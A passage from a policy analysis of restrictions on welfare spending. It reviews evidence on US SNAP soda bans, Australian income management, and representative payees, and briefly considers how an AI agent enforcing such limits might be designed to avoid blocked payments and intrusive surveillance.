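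Even a small drop in participation could cost recipients more than they gain from drinking less soda. A household that gives up the average benefit loses $4,236 a year. If 0.8% of households did so, the average loss across all recipient households would be $34, compared with a modelled gain of $24 for a family of three. The government would save the same $34, so this would mostly shift money from recipients to the government rather than change the national total.

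The court ruling may provide a better test of whether the bans reduced soda purchases. Shops in Iowa, Nebraska and West Virginia received notice to stop enforcing the bans on 2 July, and USDA has since listed 1 December as Nebraska's new start date. If the bans caused the drop, soda purchases should have recovered in those states over the summer and should drop again in Nebraska this winter.

Receipts don't show when a till wrongly refuses SNAP benefits for an item. If a shopper puts back a wrongly rejected carton of juice, the receipt is the same as if she had never picked it up, and if she pays cash, the juice looks like an ordinary purchase. To count these errors, researchers would need the tills' logs of rejected items and a correct list of eligible items to check them against.

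## Population studies of income management in Australia

Both soda studies had only six months of receipts. Australia's income management has run for 19 years and restricts at least half of a person's payment. It is potentially a far better source on how state control of benefit money affects health and schooling, but the two strongest studies of its outcomes cover only its first two years, and researchers have found later versions harder to measure.

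### Four versions of the policy

The federal government announced the first version of income management in June 2007, after an inquiry into child sexual abuse in remote Aboriginal communities. The minister wanted to "stem the flow of cash going towards substance abuse and gambling", according to Cobb-Clark, Kettlewell and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Quarantining Welfare on School Attendance in Indigenous Communities*. The policy applied to almost everyone on benefits in the listed communities, including old-age pensioners and parents whom nobody had accused of neglect. Officials phased it in between September 2007 and October 2008, and about three quarters of adults in these communities were on it at some point in those months.

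At first, people spent the restricted half at a licensed local shop, with gift cards for certain stores in larger towns, or by asking the welfare agency to pay a bill. The BasicsCard arrived in September 2008, seven weeks before the last communities joined.

Later versions selected people in other ways.

| Version | Who came under it | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Response, 2007–2010 | Almost everyone on benefits in 73 Aboriginal communities and 10 town camps | 50% |
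| New Income Management, from 2010 | People anywhere in the Northern Territory who had been on certain payments for long enough, plus people whom officials referred; later, some places in other states | 50–70% |
| Cashless Debit Card, 2016–2023 | Everyone on working-age payments in the first trial regions; in Bundaberg and Hervey Bay, only people aged 35 and under on certain payments | 80% |
| SmartCard, from March 2023 | People moved from the Cashless Debit Card and, since September 2023, all new entrants | 50–90% |

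When Parliament abolished the Cashless Debit Card, people in the Northern Territory, Cape York and Doomadgee had to stay under some form of income management, while people in the other trial regions could choose whether to stay. The Australian National Audit Office counted 16,616 people on the card in September 2022. By March 2023, 181 had chosen to move to its replacement. Up to about 12,800 people had that choice, so as few as 1.4% moved. Some of the 12,800 had probably stopped receiving welfare by then, but even if half had, fewer than 3% volunteered. People who did nothing left the scheme, so some who liked the card may not have got round to asking for its replacement.

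Labor promised before the 2022 election to end compulsory income management. In 2023, the government wrote expiry dates into four sets of rules while it consulted communities about the scheme's future. *Labor promised to end compulsory income management in 2022* (Markham and Klein, 2026), an opinion piece by two academic critics, reports that a June 2026 instrument removed those dates and that Parliament need not return to the matter until 2033. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *Social Security (Administration) Legislation Amendment (Income Management and Enhanced Income Management) Instrument* (2026) as no longer in force from 13 October. This probably does not reverse the change, because an instrument that only amends other rules usually lapses once it has changed them.

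### Who is on it now

Official figures for 6 March 2026 give the two current versions a combined total of 33,085 people, almost the same as in July.

| Place | People | Indigenous share |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Territory | 30,622 | 84% |
| Queensland | 882 | 38% |
| South Australia | 532 | 57% |
| Western Australia | 462 | 73% |
| New South Wales and Victoria | 221 | About 27% |
| Elsewhere | 366 | About 57% |
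| Total | 33,085 | 81% |

The percentages are approximate because they combine rounded figures for the two versions. The fifth and sixth rows cover only people on the SmartCard version. Indigenous people make up about a quarter of the Northern Territory's population but more than four fifths of its income management participants.

About 85% of participants are on the scheme because they are long-term recipients, or are under 25 and have received a payment for at least three of the last six months. Another 6% are young people whom the rules automatically class as vulnerable. Fewer than 1% are on it because an official or a local commission considered their individual case.

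The remaining 8% are volunteers, but they make up about two thirds of participants in Western Australia and in the Anangu Pitjantjatjara Yankunytjatjara Lands, a remote Aboriginal area of South Australia.

### The government's own evaluations

Two official reports on the first version of income management, from 2010 and 2011, were fairly positive. One concluded that people were spending more on essentials, and the other that many, especially women, had come to see the scheme as beneficial. Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Welfare Reform*, point out that both relied mainly on surveys and discussions with small groups who were not chosen at random. Nobody had collected data before the scheme began, so researchers could not check people's reports that they were buying more food.

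A study of sales records from ten community stores found no change in food spending after income management began. But those stores already offered a voluntary card that worked only for nutritious food, so the new rules may have had less effect there than elsewhere.

The largest evaluation covered the version that began in 2010 and took a consortium led by the University of New South Wales four years. *Evaluating New Income Management in the Northern Territory* (Bray, Gray and colleagues, 2014) is its final report. The Department of Social Services, which paid for the evaluation, summarises the findings as mixed and less positive than those of earlier reports. Some individuals reported improvements, but there was no evidence of significant improvement across communities.

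Self-reports are weak evidence because people may credit the scheme with changes that would have happened anyway. The lack of gains in community-wide measures is more informative because those measures cover everyone. It is still hard to interpret, because the scheme covered the whole Territory and left no similar remote communities there for comparison. Alcohol rules, policing and other services were also changing during those years.

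In 2016 the Parliament of Australia's human rights committee noted that three substantial evaluations had found income management effective only when officials first considered each person's circumstances. This finding gives some support to referrals by a social worker, but very little to a rule that puts people on income management because they have been out of work for a year.

### Birthweight

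Doyle and colleagues treated the 13-month rollout as an experiment. Suppose two women in different communities are both due in June 2008. The scheme starts in the first woman's community in November 2007 and in the second's in September 2008. Both live under the same new alcohol bans and go through the same wet season, but only the first has half her benefits restricted while pregnant.

The researchers had health records for 1,083 babies whose last trimester fell during the rollout and for about 900 conceived in 2006. They counted a baby as exposed if the scheme had begun in the mother's community before her last trimester. In the year before the rollout, average birthweight was almost the same in communities that joined early (3,072 grams) and those that joined late (3,082 grams).

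| What the comparison adjusts for | Estimated effect on birthweight | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 g | −75 to +54 g |
| Season, year, the baby's sex and the mother's age and first pregnancy | −117 g | −206 to −28 g |
| Also lasting differences between communities | −130 g | −236 to −24 g |
| Also premature birth | −95 g | −193 to +3 g |

The researchers prefer the last estimate, which is a large effect in the wrong direction. However, its interval just includes zero and the unadjusted comparison shows almost no difference, so the finding depends on the adjustments being right.

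Several checks support the finding that income management reduced birthweight. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the scheme had started one, two or three years early, they found falls of only 15 to 39 grams, which could easily be chance. Other reasonable methods gave falls of 60 to 200 grams. The version that Doyle and colleagues later published in the *Journal of Health Economics* gives an estimate of 85 grams.

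They also estimate that the share of babies weighing under 2,500 grams rose by 3 percentage points, from about 14%. The size of this rise is less certain, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way in the 2020 version. Even a simple randomised trial would need about 2,300 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size.

The researchers found no evidence that changes in fertility, smoking, drinking, antenatal care or the survival of at-risk babies explained the result. They suggest the most likely cause was that people could not access some of their money. Each recipient had to meet a caseworker to allocate the restricted half of her payment, and until she did, it stayed in an account she could not use. In late November 2007, about 23% of recipients had not done this, and half of all the restricted money was unallocated. After 13 weeks without contact,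 the agency stopped a recipient's whole payment, as it did for 1,833 people.

Doyle and colleagues assume a payment of $210 a week (all amounts are in Australian dollars). A pregnant woman who never got to see a caseworker would have lived on $105 a week for 13 weeks, leaving her $1,365 short, and would then have received nothing in week 14. A scheme meant to improve diets could plausibly have made them worse in this way. But the researchers could not see which mothers received benefits, let alone whose payments had stopped, so they reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others. In a University of Sydney (2017) release on the research, Silburn said the team did not know whether the policy itself, poor administration or resentment at compulsion had caused the harm.

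### School attendance

Cobb-Clark and colleagues applied the same method to daily attendance records from 2006 to 2009. They compared communities already on the scheme with those still waiting for it, using more than 3.5 million observations of 9,162 students.

School attendance was about 63% before the scheme. It fell by an average of 3 percentage points over the first five months, with the largest drop, about 4 points, in the third month. It then returned to about its old level but did not rise above it. The fall meant about two and a half extra days of absence for the average child.

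The timing fits the explanation about blocked money, since the disruption was worst at first and the agency later fixed it. Some children missed school because they travelled with their parents to a regional office to sort out a payment. But attendance had already slipped slightly in the months before the scheme started, possibly because families had heard rumours that schools would report to the welfare agency. Measured from that lower level, the fall is about 1 point smaller.

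Attendance among the students who usually attended most had not fully recovered after five months. This is a bad sign for a policy meant to help children, because these students' families were probably among the least likely to need it.

The researchers also used a national survey to follow 30 families who entered income management in 2008 or 2009. The scheme was supposed to protect women and old people from relatives who demanded money. The families became 29 percentage points more likely to report such demands and 20 points more likely to report that arguments had upset or involved their children. They reported no change in drinking. The survey supports the other results, but only weakly, because the sample is so small.

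### What else changed in 2007

Income management was part of a large package that also included alcohol and pornography bans, extra police, child health checks, a school meals programme and changes to housing and land. Most of the other measures do not seem to explain the two results. The bans were already in force in 88% of communities when income management reached them, and only 17 of 78 communities got extra police. The fall in attendance was larger when Cobb-Clark and colleagues left out communities that gained a police station or lost a local employment programme.

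The effect of shop licensing is harder to separate out, because a community generally needed a shop that the government could license before the scheme could start, and many shops received a provisional licence at that point. A licensed shop gained a near-monopoly on restricted spending in its community and could in theory raise prices. The studies therefore measure the combined effect of the spending limits, the shop rules and the blocked payments.

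The two studies are also not fully independent, because Schurer and Silburn worked on both and both depend on the same rollout. If officials chose the order in which communities joined for reasons related to children's health or schooling, both results could be wrong. Known characteristics of the communities explain less than about a tenth of the differences in timing. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out reasons that a census wouldn't record.

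Neither study is good evidence about the scheme today. The BasicsCard made restricted money much easier to access. By late 2008 every listed community had joined, so researchers had no comparison group for testing whether lower birthweights continued.

### Why spending limits may change little

Even a well-run scheme can affect only people who would otherwise spend less than half their payment on essentials. Suppose the man in Katherine, who gets $833.70 a fortnight, already spends $520 on rent, food and electricity. Restricting half his payment, $416.85, doesn't change what he can buy, just as the mother in Idaho could keep buying soda. If he usually spends $350 on essentials, the restriction stops him from spending about $67 on beer or saving it outside the restricted account, unless he sells some groceries for cash.

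Before 2007, the average low-income household in the Territory spent more than 60% of its money on essentials. Cobb-Clark and colleagues estimate that only 13% to 20% of similar households spent so little on essentials that the rule would have forced them to spend more. The estimate is rough because the survey included towns outside the scheme and may have missed the most remote places. If it is close to right, most participants are restricted even though the rule could change the spending of only a minority, some of whom reportedly traded cards or goods for cash.

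The soda studies are a reason for caution about this argument, because people did not fully switch to buying soda with their own money. But soda is a small part of a household's budget, and someone who wants to drink alcohol or gamble has a strong reason to work around a block.

### The Cashless Debit Card and the auditors

Although the Cashless Debit Card began as a trial, researchers had no local comparison group in the first regions, since everyone there on working-age payments was put on the card at once. Bundaberg and Hervey Bay offered a better opportunity, because researchers could have compared people just under the age limit with people just over it.

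The parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that the evaluations were inconclusive about whether the card worked and whether it caused other harms. The Australian National Audit Office had found much the same problem in its audits of the programme:

| Audit | Main finding on results |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | Monitoring and evaluation of the trial were inadequate, so it was hard to conclude whether the card reduced social harm or cost less than other methods |
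| 2021–22 | Administration was largely effective, but the department had not demonstrated that the card was meeting its objectives |
| Move to the SmartCard | The move itself was largely effective, but there was no evaluation plan and no evidence that earlier audits or evaluations had informed the new design |

The third audit also recommended checking whether product blocking works. The department agreed to this and to writing an evaluation plan.

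These audits show that the government replaced the card with a similar one without having learned whether the first one worked. They assessed the quality of measurement, so they aren't evidence that the card failed.

The cost of income management is also unclear. Doyle and colleagues cite a government estimate of about $9,000 a year per participant, which is close to the amount restricted for someone on JobSeeker. The 2026 budget sets aside $202.7 million over five years and $49.5 million a year after that, or about $1,500 a year for each current participant. New card technology may explain part of the gap, or the two figures may cover different costs.

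### Support for the card

Just over a third of Indigenous people and about a quarter of non-Indigenous people on compulsory income management wanted to stay on it, according to the first report of the 2014 evaluation, quoted in Alice Springs News' *income management a lot of pain for little gain* (2012). Some Aboriginal people have also credited income management with better diets, more savings and fewer demands from relatives. In 2022 a Senate committee heard from supporters who believed the Cashless Debit Card had helped their communities and from others who said it had done harm. The SmartCard exists partly because some communities did not want to go back to the more limited BasicsCard.

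When a Senate inquiry backed an earlier expansion of the cashless card, Labor senator Malarndirri McCarthy co-wrote a dissent calling it "racially discriminatory", SBS reported. In December 2020 she told the Senate there was no evidence that the BasicsCard had succeeded. In September 2026, as Minister for Indigenous Australians, she defended keeping it, saying that First Nations people had indicated at various points that they wanted it. The Antipoverty Centre quotes both statements in *Labor rewrites history on cashless welfare* (2026) and replies that the government has no evidence that recipients want to be forced onto a card.

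This support is mostly a reason to offer the card as a choice, since a woman may want part of her own money locked away without wanting the same rule for her neighbours. According to Markham and Klein, the government's consultation reports, tabled in September 2026, show that participants consistently want the scheme to be voluntary. The two critics are not neutral, but the finding is compatible with McCarthy's claim.

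A better argument for compulsion is that a rule a woman cannot change gives her an excuse to refuse relatives, who may press her to unlock her money if they know she can. But a voluntary card with a long notice period for leaving would give her much of the same protection. Also, in the survey of 30 families, the only direct evidence here on such demands, demands from relatives increased.

### Why the evidence is still unsettled

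The best evidence on income management comes from an unplanned comparison. Officials phased in the first version because they needed staff and licensed shops in each place, and the delay gave researchers a comparison group for only 13 months. Each new version made the existing evidence less relevant. The birthweight study mostly covers a period before the BasicsCard, and the 2014 evaluation covers the BasicsCard, which the government has since closed to new entrants.

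The government could also extend the scheme when evaluations were missing or inconclusive, while communities had no comparable way to end it. The expiry dates at least forced ministers to ask for an extension. Without them, a bad finding in 2028 would not require anyone to act until 2033.

### What an agent would need to record

A state could introduce an AI agent that enforces spending limits in the same way, covering a whole region at once and checking later whether it helped. No population study has tested such an agent, so the following requirements are inferences from what researchers lacked in Australia.

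| Problem in Australia | What the agent's operator would need from the first day |
|---|---|
| No data from before the scheme | Several months of spending, rent arrears and days without money for each person, collected before any limits begin |
| A comparison group that lasted 13 months | A start date for each place, drawn by lottery, with the last places starting at least two years after the first |
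| Money that people owned but could not reach | Each day on which someone could not spend available money, with the reason |
| Other policies arriving together | The dates of changes to benefits, prices, policing and services in each place |
| Four versions in 19 years | The version of the rules and of the software behind every decision |
| Outcomes in separate health and school records | A lawful way to link those records, agreed before launch |

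An agent could easily log payments and refusals. The first and last rows would be much harder to fill, because they require data from before the agent existed and from institutions it doesn't control. Those rows are also the most intrusive, since people who never asked for the agent would have to let researchers study their spending and their children's health. An operator could reduce the intrusion by giving researchers linked data without names, as long as the state could not use the data to police individuals.

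The third row deserves the most attention in the first weeks. Suppose the agent asks a woman to approve a budget and she doesn't reply because her phone is broken. If it holds the restricted half until she answers, it repeats the failure of 2007. It should keep paying her rent, release enough for food, and tell a person that she hasn't responded. If hundreds of people in one region don't reply, the operator should pause the rollout there before more people lose access to their money.

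## Surveys and interviews: what restriction does to dignity and relationships

Researchers can use birthweight and school attendance to show that a scheme harmed people, but they have to ask people whether it shamed them or set them against their relatives.

### Four kinds of loss

Loss of dignity takes several forms in these studies. A shopper may feel ashamed at the till, other people may learn what she buys, a relative or an official may treat her as incapable, and she may lose the choice of small things such as cigarettes or a birthday cake.

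In their surveys of SNAP households, Allcott and colleagues distinguish treatment stigma from identity stigma. Treatment stigma is the feeling that other people judge you when you use the benefit. Identity stigma is the feeling that the programme's rules disrespect or confine the people on it. Someone who orders groceries online may avoid treatment stigma but still feel identity stigma.

| Loss | How surveys measure it |
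|---|---|
| Shame at the till | How often people felt judged in the past three months when paying with SNAP, from 1 (never) to 5 (most or all of the time) |
| Being treated as incapable | Whether people find a policy disrespectful; how often having a payee embarrasses them |
| Loss of say | Whether a policy takes away freedom; arguments with a payee about spending; money for enjoyable activities |
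| Loss of privacy | The surveys discussed here report no figure for it |

Researchers have documented the stigma of poverty and welfare for decades. But Lasky Fink et al. (2026) point out in *Stigma and the Social Safety Net* that few have measured how much this stigma keeps eligible people from claiming benefits, because most research on why benefits go unclaimed has dealt with poor information and paperwork.

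### Why satisfaction with payees looks so high

The executive summary of the National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007) reports a satisfaction rate of almost 95% in the national payee survey. The detailed figures in the National Academies' *Performance of Representative Payees* add up to slightly more, with 86.5% very satisfied, 9.0% somewhat satisfied and 2.3% dissatisfied. About 88% of beneficiaries said they had never disagreed with their payee about spending, and payees gave almost the same answer.

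The survey left out many of the arrangements most likely to cause trouble. It covered individuals who were payees for fewer than 15 people, and organisations that charged no fee and served fewer than 50. According to the National Research Council, 61% of the beneficiaries had a parent as payee, 31% had another relative, and 72% lived with their payee. About a third were under 18. When a teenager's payee is his mother, his satisfaction with the payee is hard to separate from his feelings about her.

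People also tended to agree with whatever the interviewer suggested. To test for this, the researchers made up two duties: making sure the beneficiary has an interesting hobby and helping to look after a pet. Clear majorities of both payees and beneficiaries said payees had to do these things. Fear may also have affected the answers. SSA staff told the researchers that some beneficiaries kept quiet about problems because they expected the payee to retaliate. That risk is greatest for someone who lives in the payee's house.

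Answers given on beneficiaries' behalf probably had little effect on the survey results. When a beneficiary could not answer, another adult who knew them well did, but never the payee or the payee's spouse. These answers differed from beneficiaries' own answers by at most three percentage points.

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether people's needs are met. In the Social Security Administration's *Selected Characteristics and Self-Perceived Performance* (2009), the poorest payees were the most likely to be very satisfied with the help they gave, but only 85% of payees with incomes of $5,000 or less said all their beneficiary's needs were met, compared with 96% of those with incomes above $100,000. People seem to judge an arrangement by what they think is possible, and beneficiaries may do the same.

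The figure is still useful for the most common arrangement, in which the payee is a relative at home. Even if the true satisfaction rate were 85%, most beneficiaries would be content, and more than 96% of them agreed that they needed help with money. But the survey represented about 2.8 million beneficiaries aged 14 and over, so the 2.3% who were dissatisfied represent about 64,000 people.

Among beneficiaries who argued with their payee, about two thirds argued over what to buy and about half over who should decide. Nearly a quarter argued over personal habits such as smoking. About 15% of payees never gave the beneficiary any pocket money.

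### Conflict and pressure in mental illness

Adults with serious mental illness report considerably more trouble. For *Recipients of Representative Payeeship with Mental Illness* (2024), Labrum, Petros and colleagues surveyed 60 people online, 50 of whom had a relative or friend as payee. A third were dissatisfied, a third reported conflict at least sometimes, and a third reported financial leverage at least sometimes, meaning that the payee used control of their money to influence their behaviour. Relatives and friends used leverage more than professional payees did.

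With only 60 people, the true rate of dissatisfaction could be from about 21% to 45%, and an online survey may attract people with a grievance. Even the low end is about nine times the national figure. Some of that gap is probably because an adult with schizophrenia may have lost control of the money after years of managing alone, whereas a child has never controlled it.

Between 2005 and 2007, interviewers in North Carolina spoke separately to 50 adults with psychiatric disabilities and to the relatives who were their payees. Most beneficiaries were positive, and 60% strongly agreed that they trusted their payee. But 26% said that having a payee often or always made them feel they were not in control of their lives, while only 8% of payees thought so. Half the payees reported frequent conflict, compared with just over a third of beneficiaries.

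Payees and beneficiaries each seem to notice the burden that falls on them. In *A penny for your thoughts*, an interview study of money problems in psychosis, relatives described being worn down by repeated requests for money, and one had cut off help to avoid financial ruin. The people with psychosis hardly mentioned the strain on their families. A survey of payees alone will therefore understate the loss of control, and a survey of beneficiaries alone may understate the conflict.

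The North Carolina interviewers also gave both groups a calculator and asked them to add up a credit card bill. Fewer than half of each group got it right, and the groups' results did not differ significantly. Conflict was more common where the beneficiary had better money skills. A beneficiary who can add up the bill has a reasonable complaint if a relative who can't do so controls his spending. Only 28% of each group knew that the arrangement did not have to be permanent.

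The most serious finding is a link between family payees and violence. Elbogen, Swanson and colleagues (2005), in *Family representative payeeship and violence risk in severe mental illness*, interviewed 245 people on disability benefits every four months for a year. Those with a family payee had about twice the odds of being violent towards a relative, and those who also saw the payee often had about four times the odds, even after the researchers allowed for past violence and substance abuse. If 10% of comparable people without a family payee were violent, doubling the odds would mean about 18%, and quadrupling them about 31%.

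This does not prove that the arrangement caused the violence. A family may take over the money because life at home is already falling apart, and records of past violence only partly capture that. The study also measured violence by the person with the illness, not by the payee. Still, a payee who lives in the house and refuses a request for cash is an obvious target, which is a good reason to offer some families an outside payee.

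Some payees withhold money to make people keep up their treatment. In *Consumer Views of Representative Payee Use of Disability Funds*, 65% of 104 people in treatment for schizophrenia or a related disorder did not agree that this was a useful method. A sizeable minority saw some use in it, so a person could reasonably agree to such a rule in advance, though most would probably resent one that somebody else had chosen.

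Payees get blamed for some problems they don't cause. *Characteristics of Third-Party Money Management for Persons With Psychiatric Disabilities* covered 240 people in North Carolina who were about to leave hospital after an involuntary admission. Of the 102 whose benefits someone else managed, 43% said they lacked money for enjoyable activities. But people who managed their own benefits gave similar answers, so the size of the benefit is the more likely cause. People whose relatives managed the money were more likely to have enough for a social life than those with an unrelated manager, perhaps because families add some of their own money.

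Longer interviews help explain how one person can be both satisfied and resentful. Travis Labrum, who led the online survey, also interviewed five beneficiaries and seven family payees for *Perceptions of Beneficiaries with Mental Illness and Family Representative Payees*, and most were highly satisfied. But beneficiaries also felt that relatives used their illness to justify taking control, according to *What the heck is a representative payee?*, an article about the research. Labrum suggests more training for payees and an informal way to raise a concern without filing a complaint, both of which would be cheap to try.

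### What participants in the food trial thought

In the Minnesota family trial, 254 of the adults answered a questionnaire about their food-benefit card. Around nine in ten were satisfied, whichever rules they had. But more people had dropped out of the two groups that could not buy sugary foods with the card, and those who left may have been the least satisfied. The last column shows satisfaction if everyone who dropped out is counted as dissatisfied.

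| Group | Dropped out before the questionnaire | Satisfied, among those who answered | Satisfied, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban or subsidy | 11% | 93% | 83% |
| Sugar ban | 23% | About 91% | About 70% |
| Ban and fruit subsidy | 25% | 89% | 67% |

The worst case is too pessimistic, because people also drop out when they move house or get busy. The true figure is probably between the last two columns, so satisfaction may have fallen under the ban.

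The groups with a ban differed more clearly on the narrower question of whether the programme helped them buy the kinds of food they wanted. In the ban-only group, 82% said yes, compared with 92% of those who also had the subsidy. The subsidy may have made up for some of the loss of choice.

Most people under the ban supported it in their own words, usually because it helped them eat better. One called it a relief not to worry about paying for healthy food. The objections were practical as well as moral. Parents disliked saying no to a child in the shop, and one mother said a doctor had recommended a sports drink for her daughter. Others could not tell which foods counted as sugary, and one remarked that "sugar is in almost everything".

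These people had volunteered for the trial, and their cards never failed at the till. The money was also extra, and a rule attached to new money is easier to welcome than one added to a benefit a family already relies on.

### Feeling judged after the SNAP restrictions

The 2026 restrictions applied to people who had not volunteered. Allcott and colleagues surveyed households in December 2025, before any ban began, and again in July 2026. As in their analysis of purchases, they compared the ten states with the rest of the country, using 4,456 households that were on SNAP at the first survey. The table shows the changes on the five-point scale and in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers normally vary.

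| Statement or question | Average before the bans | Change in points | Change in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often they felt judged when paying with SNAP | 2.19 | +0.13 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| The state's SNAP policies are disrespectful | About 3 | +0.16 | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.23) |
| The state's SNAP policies take away personal freedom | About 3 | +0.22 | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) |

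All three changes are statistically significant and fairly small. The average would rise by 0.13 points if 13 recipients in 100 moved up one step, for example from feeling judged "rarely" to "sometimes", or if about three in 100 went from "never" to "most or all of the time". The average doesn't show whether many people are slightly uncomfortable or a few are miserable, and that difference should matter to policymakers.

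The question about feeling judged also doesn't show what caused the rise. It could have been refusals at the till, cashiers' remarks, or months of news coverage about what poor people drink.

A randomly chosen half of the respondents read a description of the restrictions at the start of the survey. This reminder roughly doubled the effect on the two statements about policy but barely changed the answers about feeling judged. The researchers take this as a sign that the restrictions caused the resentment. It also suggests the resentment is weaker when people aren't thinking about the rules. If the reminder exactly doubled the effect, the feeling of lost freedom would rise by about 0.11 standard deviations without it and 0.23 with it.

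SNAP recipients were much less supportive of the restrictions than other people were. In July 2026, 18% of recipients strongly supported them, compared with 34% of non-recipients, and 28% of recipients strongly opposed them, compared with 11% of non-recipients. Opponents' most common reason was that people should make their own decisions, followed by the worry that recipients would feel judged. Living under a ban had no significant effect on support.

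Allcott and colleagues' estimate of the cost of stigma from a national ban works out to between $10 and $16 a year for each of about 42 million people. The total is a rough guide at best, because people find it hard to put a price on an insult, but it is better than leaving stigma out, which would value it at nothing.

### Australian cardholders

Most people surveyed for the 2014 evaluation of Australian income management did not want to stay on it, but just over a third of the Indigenous participants did. For some of them, the restriction may have increased their control over their own income by giving them a reason to refuse relatives who asked for money.

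These answers came from people already living under the scheme, and the question didn't separate their reasons for wanting to stay or leave. Someone might want to stay because the card protects her from a cousin or because leaving requires a form and an interview, while another person might want to leave only because the card doesn't work at the market. The share who would ask for such a card is probably well under a third, given how few people volunteered for the Cashless Debit Card's replacement.

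Anyone who recognises a BasicsCard knows that the shopper is on income management. The other current card, the SmartCard, should attract less attention because it is a Visa card, unless a shop refuses it.

### Chosen or imposed, seen or unseen

Two features of a restriction seem likely to affect dignity, namely whether the person chose it and whether strangers can see it.

| | The person chose it | Someone else imposed it |
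|---|---|---|
| Strangers can see it | A volunteer paying with a BasicsCard | A SNAP card that won't pay for cola |
| Strangers can't see it | A patient who leaves a chequebook with an adviser | A relative as payee |

No study has varied these two features separately, and the people in each box differ in many other ways. Still, the case of payees shows that a restriction can do harm even when other people can't see it. A shop assistant does not know that a customer's sister controls her benefits, yet a quarter of the North Carolina beneficiaries felt that they had lost control of their lives. Those who trusted their payee were less likely to feel this way.

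Whether people choose the restriction probably matters more. In the trials of voluntary money management, most patients let an adviser store their money, and they could lift this limit themselves.

Some families look for a compromise between controlling the money and leaving it entirely to the recipient. In *Experiences of an unconditional cash transfer intervention among young adults*, a study of South Africans who had recently had a first episode of psychosis, one caregiver suggested that the young man receive the money himself and help decide how to use it, so that he would know when it had run out and wouldn't fight his family for it. Another wanted to guide her son without making him feel that she was "belittling him in any way".

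### What a discreet agent would change

An AI agent could make the refusal private. It could have warned the man in Boise about the cola on his phone before he joined the queue, so that no cashier had to refuse it in front of other customers. It could also have prevented some of the confusion that annoyed parents in Minnesota by telling them at the shelf which foods counted as sugary.

This would help him feel less judged, but he still couldn't spend his benefit on cola, and in the surveys the sense of lost freedom rose at least as much as the feeling of being judged. If one reminder in a questionnaire doubled the resentment, an agent that explained the rule on every shopping trip might make that loss feel even worse. It would be better for the agent to explain the rule clearly once, and afterwards only when he asks or when an item is refused. Hiding the rule would spare his feelings but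 leave him unable to object to it.

An agent that paid the rent and released the pocket money on schedule could spare the woman on SSI and her sister some weekly arguments, and it would add up the bills correctly. But most disputes between payees and beneficiaries are about what the money is for and who decides, and correct sums don't settle those. An agent also wouldn't lend the woman $20 of its own for a friend's birthday, as a sister might.

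Being watched is the harm that software could worsen most. A sister who hands over $90 in cash doesn't know what it buys, but an agent that put all $994 on one card would have a record of every pregnancy test, bus ticket and packet of cigarettes. If a clinic or SSA could read that record, it could act on it. Some relatives now occasionally use money as leverage, and software could make this automatic, for example by cutting pocket money after every missed appointment.

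A designer could limit this by leaving the $90 out of the record. Auditors then couldn't trace about 9% of her income, a small loss compared with letting her buy something without anyone knowing. For the rest, the operator should ask beneficiaries about privacy directly, away from their payees, since the existing surveys provide no baseline.

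## Court cases and appeal rules: who can challenge a restriction

People who resent a restriction can sometimes get it lifted, but their chances depend on which decision they challenge. The last two rows of the table cover Kenya's cash programme and Australia's Northern Territory, and the others cover the United States.

| Decision | Who makes it | On what basis | What the person affected can do |
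|---|---|---|---|
| An adult needs a payee | SSA | A court finding, a doctor's statement, an interview, or reports from family and friends | Appeal within SSA |
| Who the payee will be | SSA | The beneficiary's advance choices, and each candidate's relationship and record | Appeal within SSA |
| The payee won't buy something | The payee | The payee's view of what the beneficiary needs | Complain to SSA, or ask for a different payee |
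| A payee has misused money | SSA | Receipts, ledgers and interviews | Report the misuse and wait for SSA to investigate |
| A till refuses a SNAP item | The shop, applying the state's list | The shop's reading of that list | Pay with other money, or sue over the list |
| A household misses a condition | Programme officials, relying mostly on volunteers | A missed clinic visit or missed school | Ask for a waiver if no school or clinic is within reach |
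| A person goes onto income management | For most people, a fixed rule | Age and time on a payment | Seek a review, or apply for an exemption |

### Appeals about payees

According to the Congressional Research Service, before SSA appoints a payee for an adult, it must find that she can neither manage her benefits nor direct someone else to manage them. Suppose the woman on SSI had a stroke and could no longer read her bills, but could still tell her sister which ones to pay and how much to keep for food. She would be directing someone else to manage her money, so by the wording of the test she would not need a payee.

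The test gives her something definite to argue about on appeal. SSA relied on two electricity cut-offs, an interview and a doctor's letter. She could reply that she has since set up automatic payments, and offer a letter from her own doctor or a friend.

SSA may use a relative's statement as evidence that someone can't manage their money, and it usually prefers relatives to organisations as payees, so a sister who reports unpaid bills may end up controlling the money. A beneficiary who distrusts her sister may have to appeal twice, once against the finding that she can't manage her money and once against the choice of payee. Naming preferred payees in advance is easier, but she has to do it while she can still manage her money.

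SSA's finding applies only to SSA benefits. Other agencies, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, make their own decisions about who needs help, so a veteran who receives benefits from both agencies may have to contest two findings. SSA can also change its finding if it has reason to think a person's needs have changed, but the North Carolina interviews showed that many people don't know this.

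Both appeals are about the arrangement itself. If the sister refuses to buy a winter coat, the beneficiary can complain to SSA, but a refusal is not misuse, and staff can close the complaint informally as unfounded. The beneficiary has a better case if her sister repeatedly refuses such requests. A payee must meet current needs, including clothing and "personal comfort items", and SSA may replace a payee who is no longer suitable. So the beneficiary can get the coat only by persuading her sister or trying to have her removed as payee. Few people would try to remove a relative they live with, even though most arguments between payees and beneficiaries are about what to buy.

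A misuse finding mainly affects the payee, who must repay the money and may be fined or imprisoned if convicted. Beneficiaries face a problem before any finding is made, because SSA has left many allegations of misuse uninvestigated for years.

### Five SNAP recipients sue

A state's SNAP list applies to every household, so no one has a personal finding to appeal. Instead, five recipients sued USDA on 11 March 2026 over the waivers in their states, with lawyers from an advocacy group, the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), and from a private firm. The table gives their reasons, as summarised in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Aragon v. Rollins* (2026).

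| Plaintiff | State | Why the restricted products mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Nieves Aragon | Colorado | She has type 1 diabetes, and juice boxes or small cans of soda raise her blood sugar fastest |
| Marc Craig | Iowa | He has diabetes and kidney disease, and could not reliably buy packaged salads and sandwiches or use SNAP for hydration drinks |
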